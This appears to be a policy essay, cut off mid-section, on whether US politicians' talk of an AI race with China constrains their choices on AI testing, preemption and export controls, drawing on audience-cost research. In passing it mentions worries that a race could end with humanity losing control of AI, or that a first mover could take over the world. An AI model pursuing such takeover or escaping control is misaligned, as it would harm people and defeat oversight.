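# How talk of an AI race with China can bind US policymakers

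## What it means for a leader to be trapped by race language

The race frame is the public claim that the United States and China are competing for a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) that one of them will win. Politicians of both American parties make this claim. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples, including Republican senator Ted Cruz on how to beat China and Democratic senator Chuck Schumer on what happens if America falls behind. Such statements may later bind the politicians who made them. A leader who comes to favour regulating AI, or cooperating with China on safety, may find it too damaging to change position.

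On May 21, 2026, about three hours before the signing ceremony, President Donald Trump called off an order to set up voluntary government testing of the most capable AI models before their release. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Twelve days later he signed a slightly weaker version.

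### The four parts of entrapment

Rhetorical entrapment is a situation in which a leader's own earlier public words make a policy the leader might now prefer too costly to adopt. It takes four things:

1. A public claim. At an event in July 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race", Trump declared that America had started the race and was going to win it, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).
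2. A standard of conduct that the claim implies. Someone who has promised to win a race should not slow down on purpose or help the other runner.
3. An audience that can punish. Voters, party colleagues, donors or allied governments must notice a gap between words and deeds, care about it, and have some way to make the leader pay.
4. A policy the leader would otherwise choose. A promise not to regulate AI does not trap a leader who never wanted to regulate it.

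The cancelled ceremony fits this definition less well than it seems to. The claim and the standard are clear. Trump had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign, which suggests that he favoured the order, or at least that his staff did. But the audience fits poorly, because some of the people best placed to punish him wanted more than the order contained. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory.

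The idea comes from research on the European Union. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024) revisits Frank Schimmelfennig's account of why governments that opposed admitting eastern European states gave way. In his account, supporters of admission shamed them with the liberal principles they had always professed. The governments still had objections, but they gave in because inconsistency would have damaged their reputation. Applying this to AI requires some care, since those governments belonged to a community that valued consistent argument. Thomas Risse, one of the contributors, doubts that populist leaders share that commitment, though he adds that even they have to justify their policies to somebody.

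Repetition can also make words lose their effect. Scherzinger calls this rhetorical hollowing in *'Acting under Chapter 7'*, and looked for both hollowing and entrapment in United Nations Security Council speeches and resolutions from 1995 to 2017. Mentions of "human rights" were associated with higher odds that the Council would authorise force, while mentions of "terrorism" were associated with lower odds. So American leaders' constant talk of a race is not, by itself, evidence that the talk binds them.

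### The policies at stake

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with another signature, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies.

Testing before release means government experts examine a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, before the public gets it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order that Trump signed on June 2, keeps this testing voluntary. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft. Under one clause, none of this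 authorises a mandatory licence.

Supporters of preemption, federal action that overrides state AI laws, also invoke the race. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who warned, during a push for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". In November 2025, Trump tied his call for a single federal standard to China, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025).

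In 2022 the Biden administration tightened export controls, mainly to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, the writer Chris Miller traces the decision to the National Security Council's conclusion that such chips would drive progress in AI. Here the race frame favours more government intervention, because holding a rival back protects a lead just as speeding up does. The frame is an argument against whatever seems to slow the American side, rather than against regulation in general.

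### From "we are in a race" to "we must not slow down"

A race in the everyday sense has a finish line and one winner, decided by speed. Listeners who are told that their country is in a race can conclude that keeping the lead matters most, and that there should be no safety rules because they would slow the country down and put its lead at risk. Cruz went from the race to opposing regulation in one sentence, arguing that the way to beat China is to outrace it in innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

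Suppose the American lead is *L* months, a safety rule delays American developers by *d* months, and Chinese developers lose *c* months over the same period, through their own rules or through an agreement. The lead afterwards is *L* − *d* + *c*. The race counts against the rule only if three things are true, none of which follows from the mere existence of a race: *d* is more than trivial, *c* is smaller than *d*, and losing *d* − *c* months matters a good deal.

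The delay to the underlying technology, *d*, is probably well under 90 days, even if customers wait the full 90, because a company can train its next model while officials test the last one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who defend the order, concede that the wait is a real disadvantage, since a company that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. Three months also sounds like most of the American lead. *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that experts put that lead at a few months in January 2026. But testing may also help adoption, because large firms that are unsure of a new model's risks may hesitate to use it until someone has checked it.

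China is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can regulate AI heavily and stay competitive. Since 2023 its developers have had to register public generative models with the government and test them on thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, at least 90 percent of which the models must answer "correctly." Some companies waited months for approval, and others left generative AI altogether. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China largely caught up with the United States over the same few years. He credits research talent and the resources of big technology companies, helped by a flexible style of rule-making, rather than the rules themselves. China's record is good evidence that a country can do both, but it doesn't show that the rules did not slow China down, because nobody knows how fast it would have gone without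 them.

The most commonly stated premise is that China would not slow down as well. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin attributes it to the heads of Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory and flatly rejects it. He answers that China regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe does, and that its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because much of the checking concerns political content, and a censored model can be as capable as an uncensored one. How hard China is pushing at the frontier matters more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The value of *c* also depends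 partly on diplomacy. A deal in which the United States slows only if China does too, and each can check on the other, would make *c* roughly equal to *d*.

The value of a few months' lead is also disputed. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, a short lead could compound into a decisive one, and some writers think the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible already in the use of AI coding agents to build AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt that leads in AI last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute this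 to factories and tacit know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and poached researchers. Their main arguments against compounding are diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. This part of their case is the most vulnerable if AI keeps taking over AI research.

Even if all three premises are true, a leader still has to compare the lost months with the harm that the rule would prevent, and someone talking about a race can easily skip that comparison. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it openly when he ordered AI into military systems, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between an AI system's goals and human ones). Rendall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, because a race could end with humanity losing control of the technology.

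Race language can bind a leader whether or not the race is real, because an audience's willingness to hold a leader to a claim depends on whether it believes and remembers the claim, not on whether the claim is true. Entrapment requires only that enough people accept the argument's premises or don't notice that it has any. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right on every point, race language could still constrain American leaders.

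### Other explanations of the same behaviour

A leader who talks about a race and then refuses to slow down may simply believe in the race rather than be trapped by the language. In September 2026, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He does not sound constrained by an earlier promise. One source, describing the cancelled ceremony, said Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the race would be a convenient reason for doing what he already wanted to do.

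Believing in the race does not determine a policymaker's position on testing, though. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly in the White House faction that wanted the order signed. About a month later, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

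Pressure from companies and donors may also constrain a leader. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called Trump on the morning he was due to sign an AI executive order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played key roles in the lobbying. Some firms also have a direct stake in the rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists Pentagon business worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale AI.

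Events in September 2026 partly test this explanation. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of America's frontier models, all called for a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea within days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If he simply did what AI companies asked, he should have wavered. But these three companies are not the whole industry, and Meta was not among them.

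The last rival explanation is that leaders face a real strategic constraint. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. AI may be especially prone to this. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the rivalry depends on how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones. On this view, a president who had never used the word "race" would face the same pressure to keep going.

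These explanations differ in what would change the leader's behaviour. A sincere believer would respond to new evidence about China or about AI's dangers, and a leader under company pressure would respond to the companies changing sides. A leader under a strategic constraint would respond to a Chinese slowdown that Americans could verify. A trapped leader would need an audience that has stopped caring or a way to describe the new policy as part of winning. In practice the causes mix. Sacks reportedly raised the concern by telephone that voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead, so the lobbying itself used race language.

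### Signs to look for

Private preferences are hard to observe, so the evidence for entrapment has to come from conduct. Three signs would count.

- **A leader drops a measure already favoured and cites the race.** There has to be some record of the earlier favour, such as a draft, a speech or a guest list. The cancelled ceremony qualifies, with the reservation that a public reason can be cover for a telephone call. And the order came back: whatever pulled Trump away in May cost 60 days of the testing window and left the policy standing.
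- **Opponents quote the leader's own race words.** General talk about China is not enough. Sheehan calls competition with China the constant refrain of people who oppose AI regulation, and expects them to use it against any stronger order. But anyone can use that refrain against anyone. Entrapment requires that it hurts more because the leader said it first.
- **A leader who departs from the frame loses support or works hard to justify the change.** House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks in September 2026 have something of this. He acknowledged a need for "some guardrails" and insisted that America must not lose its edge over China, though a sincere believer might well say the same.

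If a leader departed from the race frame and nobody punished the departure or felt the need to explain it, that would be evidence against entrapment. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the frame evidently does not rule out all cooperation.

Quiet departures from race talk are harder to interpret. The White House finalised its AI testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Schimmelfennig expected public decisions to bind more tightly than private ones. A president worried about his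 own race talk would therefore have reason to keep such a system out of public view, but so would officials who only wanted to protect a classified test.

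## Race language in US government statements, 2017 to 2026

How much a claim about the AI race can bind a speaker depends on what it commits them to. "America leads the world in AI" is a description, and a later safety rule doesn't contradict it. "America must keep its lead" sets a goal. A politician can fail to reach that goal, but one who wants safety rules can still argue that they serve it. "Government must get out of the way" is a rule for action, and a leader who regulates breaks it. Between 2017 and 2025, official American statements about AI moved from descriptions and goals towards rules, though the documents leave more room for safety measures than their slogans do.

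### Leadership, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", one at least as consequential as the space race. Some politicians were using race language before China published its plan. Ted Cruz opened a Senate hearing in autumn 2016 by warning about "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*.

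In his first National Security Strategy, from December 2017, Trump made only a vague promise to prioritise technologies "critical to economic growth and security", listing AI last, after others such as gene editing and nanotechnology. The strategy probably had more influence on how Washington saw China. One speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traced the idea of China as America's main rival to the strategy documents of 2017 and 2018, and said Biden had largely continued this approach.

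The first Trump administration made its main statement on AI on February 11, 2019, in Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Trump wrote that the United States "is the world leader" in AI research and deployment, and that continued leadership was "of paramount importance" to its economy and security. The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position", a goal that came with no rule against regulation. Trump also promised to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries" but didn't name any, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN pointed out in *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019).

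In 2018, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners warned that unless the United States acted, it would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within a decade, a line quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. They recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial AI companies and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, none of which would stop a president from regulating AI.

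### A lead with safeguards under Biden

In a September 2022 speech, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, including advanced chips. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the administration turned that goal into export controls on chips.

Officials used similar language in private. Axios journalists reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China. The journalists wrote that the officials also had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but had calculated each move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). People speaking anonymously have less reason to perform for voters, so this is some evidence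 that the officials believed what they said.

Biden publicly combined talk of the race with a case for safety rules. In his farewell address he warned that "unless safeguards are in place, AI could spawn new threats", and said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that argues against using the race to justify deregulation, quotes both statements. Schumer had also combined the two in June 2023, when he launched a framework for AI legislation. He called innovation "our north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules. Neither had promised to leave AI companies alone, so neither contradicted himself by proposing safeguards.

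### "Dominance" and "winning"

Three days into his second term, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The 2019 wording used the same verbs, but with "leadership position" instead of "dominance".

The change was less sharp than the comparison suggests. The order's title still refers to "American Leadership", and Trump wrote in its opening section that he was acting to "retain global leadership". The order doesn't contain the words "race" or "China". Its practical force comes from telling officials to review everything done under Biden's revoked AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might "present obstacles to" the new policy. Safety measures, at least those left over from Biden, were therefore to be judged by whether they might hinder the goal of dominance.

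Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. His speech contained all three kinds of commitment. The Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him as saying that America "is the leader in AI" and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". He also warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In the passages that Abiri quotes, Vance mostly discussed China separately from regulation, describing authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance and propaganda and cautioning Europeans against partnering with them. He opposed heavy regulation because it would hurt the industry, a reason that does not depend on a race.

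In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published under the heading "Winning the Race", combined the language of a race with that of dominance. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. They also described Trump's January order as a call to "retain dominance in this global race", although the order did not mention a race. In a White House release, Rubio called victory "non-negotiable".

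The plan then says that to keep America's lead, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". It directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal funds. Axios (2025) summed up the plan as a green light for the industry to move as fast as it wants in the name of global competition.

But the plan's wording is softer than that. Agencies are to remove rules that "unnecessarily" hinder AI, and states may still pass "prudent laws". The introduction commits the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", and a later chapter covers keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. This wording left room for Trump's 2026 order on voluntary testing, which broke no promise in the plan even if it fit poorly with the slogan. Trump's speeches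 would better support a charge of inconsistency.

By June 2026 the commitment had also become more personal. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page, on the government's AI website, included the words "Under President Trump, our Nation will win". Because this prediction names the president, a perceived loss would be easier to blame on him than a failure to "sustain and enhance" something. The prediction also gives him an incentive to define winning generously. Sacks has described victory as a world that runs on American technology, a definition that sets no limit on domestic safety rules.

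### One race, many policies

Members of Congress have used the frame to support almost anything that touches AI. Roll Call collected examples from early 2026:

- Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked an "AI arms race" at a committee session on a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries.
- Andy Barr, also a Republican, invoked it in favour of coal, since data centres need electricity and China was building coal plants.
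- Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, agreed that America must lead the AI race, and on those grounds accused the administration of "ceding our advantages" by allowing some chip sales to China.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told the newspaper that people use the narrative "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

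This flexibility counts against a strong version of the entrapment claim. Politicians can support the race while favouring either more or less government, so supporting it alone rules out very little. A narrower pledge made alongside it could bind them, such as Cruz's promise not to burden developers with European-style rules. Republicans have made such pledges much more often than Democrats, so race language should constrain the two parties differently.

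Constant use may also be emptying the phrase of meaning, an effect Scherzinger looked for in repeated words at the United Nations. In a House hearing in January 2026, Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained that talk of winning the AI race had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. The Intercept (2019) had made a similar criticism more than six years earlier, mocking the line that China "will beat us there" because nobody had explained where "there" was.

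### What researchers have counted

The shift from "leadership" to "dominance" and "winning" appears in a handful of prominent documents, which may not be typical. Nobody appears to have systematically counted how often presidents or members of Congress have called AI a race since 2017. The closest studies measured news articles or agency documents, and the largest of them cover nothing after 2020.

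In an early study called *Mainframes*, researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs* for descriptions of AI development as a race between two or more actors. They sorted these descriptions by whether they were meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or criticise the race frame. Explanation was the most common purpose, but the share of articles that used the frame to motivate change or that criticised it grew. In the United States, the people most often associated with motivational uses came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles containing the frame kept growing, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan.

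In a much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published between 2012 and 2020 by 325 US news sources, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted a "competition" frame wherever AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry", and compared this frame with three others.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
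|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work (AI replaces human labour) | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush (AI creates great wealth) | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots (weapons that choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it was about as common as the other three combined. But it appeared in only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, and over the whole period more than 95 percent of AI articles used none of the four.

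These figures are also weaker evidence about China than they seem, because the search terms catch business rivalry as well. The competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organisation. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 percent. Many of those uses presumably came from companies talking about their own markets.

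*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) provides the best evidence on official language. It codes, paragraph by paragraph, 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key texts on AI, about 2,300 pages in total. An innovation frame appeared in 59 of them and an ethical frame in 57. A geopolitical frame, which is broader than a race frame, appeared in only 37, even though the race frame was supposedly taking hold in those years.

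Although the documents often mentioned ethics in their statements of principle, they rarely gave it as a reason for urgency. When they cited particular events as reasons to act, nearly 96 percent of the citations were to things like military developments and technical advances, and very few were to scandals or protests. Schiff alone classified the paragraphs, so there is no check on whether another reader would have classified them the same way.

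There is less research on Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) closely reads six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, looking for assumptions that the speakers shared and signs of industry influence rather than counting phrases. Nobody seems to have measured whether the "dominance" language of 2025 was a real break in how officials talk.

### How companies supplied the frame

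Companies used the race frame from the beginning, usually when they wanted something from the government. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) According to Transformer, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018, his notes, quoted by Abiri, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI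 War".

In March 2025, as the administration prepared its Action Plan, AI companies made submissions that used the race to argue both against regulation and for government testing. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every policy proposal. It warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also put its requests in terms of national strength, but both it and OpenAI wanted a larger federal role in security, including agencies able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

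It is harder to show that officials took the race framing from companies. Google, for instance, was repeating the wording of Trump's January order when it welcomed the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Cruz's 2016 hearing also came before most of the lobbying that Transformer describes.

The stronger evidence is about personnel. Schmidt's commission was full of industry insiders. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the hosts of the July 2025 summit where Trump launched the Action Plan were the Hill and Valley Forum, which links technology investors with politicians, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. When the same people move between the companies and the government, there may be no clear answer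 to which side persuaded the other.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND. Transformer lists both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

### What outlasts the speaker

Once the race frame is in a government document, officials who never used it themselves have to act on it, whether or not Trump repeats it in a speech. Trump's 2019 order put a standing Select Committee on AI in charge of coordinating federal AI work and told the heads of research agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The following year, Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which is still in the US Code. The 2025 Action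 Plan requires the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

Schmidt's commission closed in 2021, but its staff and ideas carried over to other institutions. Jason Matheny, who had worked there, joined the Biden White House and helped create the chip controls. Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. At that group's summit in 2022, Sullivan gave his speech about the largest possible lead.

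Executive orders have been much less durable. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and on the day he released the Action Plan he revoked another, which Biden had signed less than a week before leaving. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists both revocations alongside the 2020 act, which neither affected. The "dominance" policy could be revoked just as easily. Nobody could sue a future president for departing from it, because the January 2025 order creates no right that a private party can enforce, so any penalty would have to be political.

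Constraints imposed by committees and statutes differ from rhetorical entrapment because they can bind a president who has never mentioned a race, and they don't depend on an audience noticing any inconsistency. The two can reinforce each other, since an official whose job is to remove obstacles to dominance is also well placed to remind the president of having asked for it. But when a policy survives because an agency keeps carrying out old instructions, its survival reflects bureaucratic inertia and shouldn't count as evidence of rhetorical entrapment.

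### Did officials simply respond to China?

Officials may have talked about a race because they saw one. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) treats the competition as real and describes how belief in American leadership collapsed in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Abiri, who thinks the race is a terrible reason to deregulate, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

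Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who has written at length on the subject, argues that the idea of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. As evidence, Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to a Foreign Affairs article by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official.

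China is plainly trying to build leading AI companies and depend less on American technology. It is much less clear whether its government is racing to AGI, and Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, suspects that the two countries are pursuing different goals. An American official could have good grounds for saying "China is catching up" but poor grounds for saying that whoever gets to AGI first wins everything.

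Chinese progress explains the urgency in official statements well, but it explains the policies attached to them poorly. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the model's success can hardly have been the reason. Sacks later cited that success as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Concern about China led Biden's officials to restrict chip exports while asking American developers for safety reports, but it led Trump's officials to treat safety rules as obstacles.

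## Audience costs: what leaders lose by going back on their words

An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home for going back on a public commitment. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why governments ever believe one another's military threats. It is the most detailed account of how words could bind the politician who spoke them. But applying it to AI takes some care, and critics doubt that it explains much even about military crises.

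### Fearon's argument

Any government can threaten war, including one with no intention of fighting, so an adversary has good reason to ignore threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, proposed that domestic politics can make a threat believable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Two governments want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight for it. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate.
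2. Leaders escalate in public, for instance by threatening force or moving troops, while people at home watch. Fearon counted rival ministers and Senate committees among this audience, as well as ordinary citizens.
3. A leader who backs down loses the territory and also pays an extra penalty for having retreated in public. The penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.
4. Eventually the penalty is so large that the leader would rather fight than retreat, even if fighting looked like a bad idea at the start.
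5. A leader who is bluffing wants to stay well away from that point. An adversary who sees a leader keep escalating can infer that the leader probably means it.

In simplified form, let *W* be what fighting is worth to the leader, on a scale where quietly conceding counts as zero, and let *A*(*t*) be the audience cost after *t* days of public confrontation. If the adversary will not yield, the leader fights when

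*W* > −*A*(*t*).

Suppose fighting is worth −10. After a week the audience cost is 4, so the leader backs down and loses 4 rather than 10. After a month the leader has raised the audience cost to 15, so fighting is now the smaller loss, even though the territory is worth no more than before.

Slantchev's *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* lists five premises of the model, including that leaders have no other way to coerce an opponent and that the costs can grow large enough to make war preferable. Fearon assumed that audiences punish retreat but did not explain why. Some scholars have since suggested that voters want to protect the country's reputation for keeping its word, and others that a leader who has to back down looks incompetent.

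### The rule for a leader who has promised to win

Now take a president who has promised to win the AI race and is considering a safety measure. Let *B* be the benefit of the measure as the president sees it, *C* its direct cost and *A* the audience cost of seeming to go back on the promise, all in the same units. The president should adopt the measure only if

*B* > *C* + *A*.

The direct cost, *C*, includes any months lost to China and anything angry companies or donors might do, so sincere belief in the race and fear of the technology lobby both raise *C* rather than *A*. Rhetorical entrapment happens only when *B* is larger than *C* but no larger than *C* + *A*.

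If *B* is 10 and *C* is 7, an audience cost of 2 makes the measure less attractive but doesn't stop it, while an audience cost of 5 does. Race language should therefore matter most for measures that a leader only mildly favours. If a president became convinced that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, *B* would outweigh any plausible *A*.

In Fearon's case, the leader gains something from being bound, because the adversary may give way. A president who promises to win the AI race, by contrast, wants applause, investment or votes, and being bound is an unwanted side effect. The promise can bind the president even if no foreign government notices or believes it. Some well-known objections to Fearon, such as that adversaries don't understand each other's domestic politics, therefore don't weaken the claim about AI. But the claim still depends on voters punishing inconsistency,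 so objections about whether they do so at all seriously weaken it.

### What happens when voters read about a broken promise

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that leaders lose public approval when they go back on their word. In survey experiments, respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and Tomz varied how the American president responded. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. American troops stay at home in both versions, so any difference in approval must come from the threat. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president made the empty threat. The drop appeared under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before backing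 down.

Tomz also asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reports that 72 percent objected to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61 percent after excluding those who thought the president incompetent for having misread the situation.

Levy and colleagues tested whether voters also punish a leader who promises not to act and then acts. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them one of six versions of the invasion story.

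| What the president said first | What the president did | Share approving |
|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | 29% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

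Leaders lost 22 points for failing to carry out the threat (51 against 29), with a margin of error from 16 to 30. They lost 12 points for breaking the promise to stay out (53 against 41), with a margin from 4 to 19. Voters punished both kinds of inconsistency, but punished the empty threat more. The respondents were younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general, though the results looked similar within subgroups.

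The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a politician who has promised to keep government out of the way of AI companies, because a safety rule would break a promise not to act. But opponents could describe the same rule as a retreat from a race the leader had vowed to win, which sounds more like the empty threat. How much the leader loses by reversing may depend on which description voters hear first.

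In these experiments, leaders could also avoid most or all of the penalty for going back on their word by citing new information. In Levendusky and Horowitz's 2012 study, 39 percent of respondents approved of a president who backed down after receiving new information, compared with 33 percent for one who had never made a threat, although the difference was not statistically significant. Levy and colleagues found a much bigger effect. A president who cited new information after an empty threat did 14 points better than one who had promised to stay out all along. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, citing new information reduced the loss from 12 points to 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

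A president who changes course on AI will usually have new information to cite, since a more capable model comes out every few months. I would not expect citing it to make a 14-point difference.

The researchers told respondents, as plain fact, that the information existed and that military experts agreed with the decision. In a follow-up survey, each element helped on its own, and the information helped slightly more. In a real dispute over AI, the experts would disagree on television, and opponents would call the information an excuse.

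### Which part of the penalty is about inconsistency

When a president threatens force and then backs down, voters may disapprove of the broken promise, the original threat, or both. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) calls the penalty for the broken promise an inconsistency cost and the penalty for threatening force a belligerence cost. Experiments that only compare this president with one who stays out measure the two costs combined.

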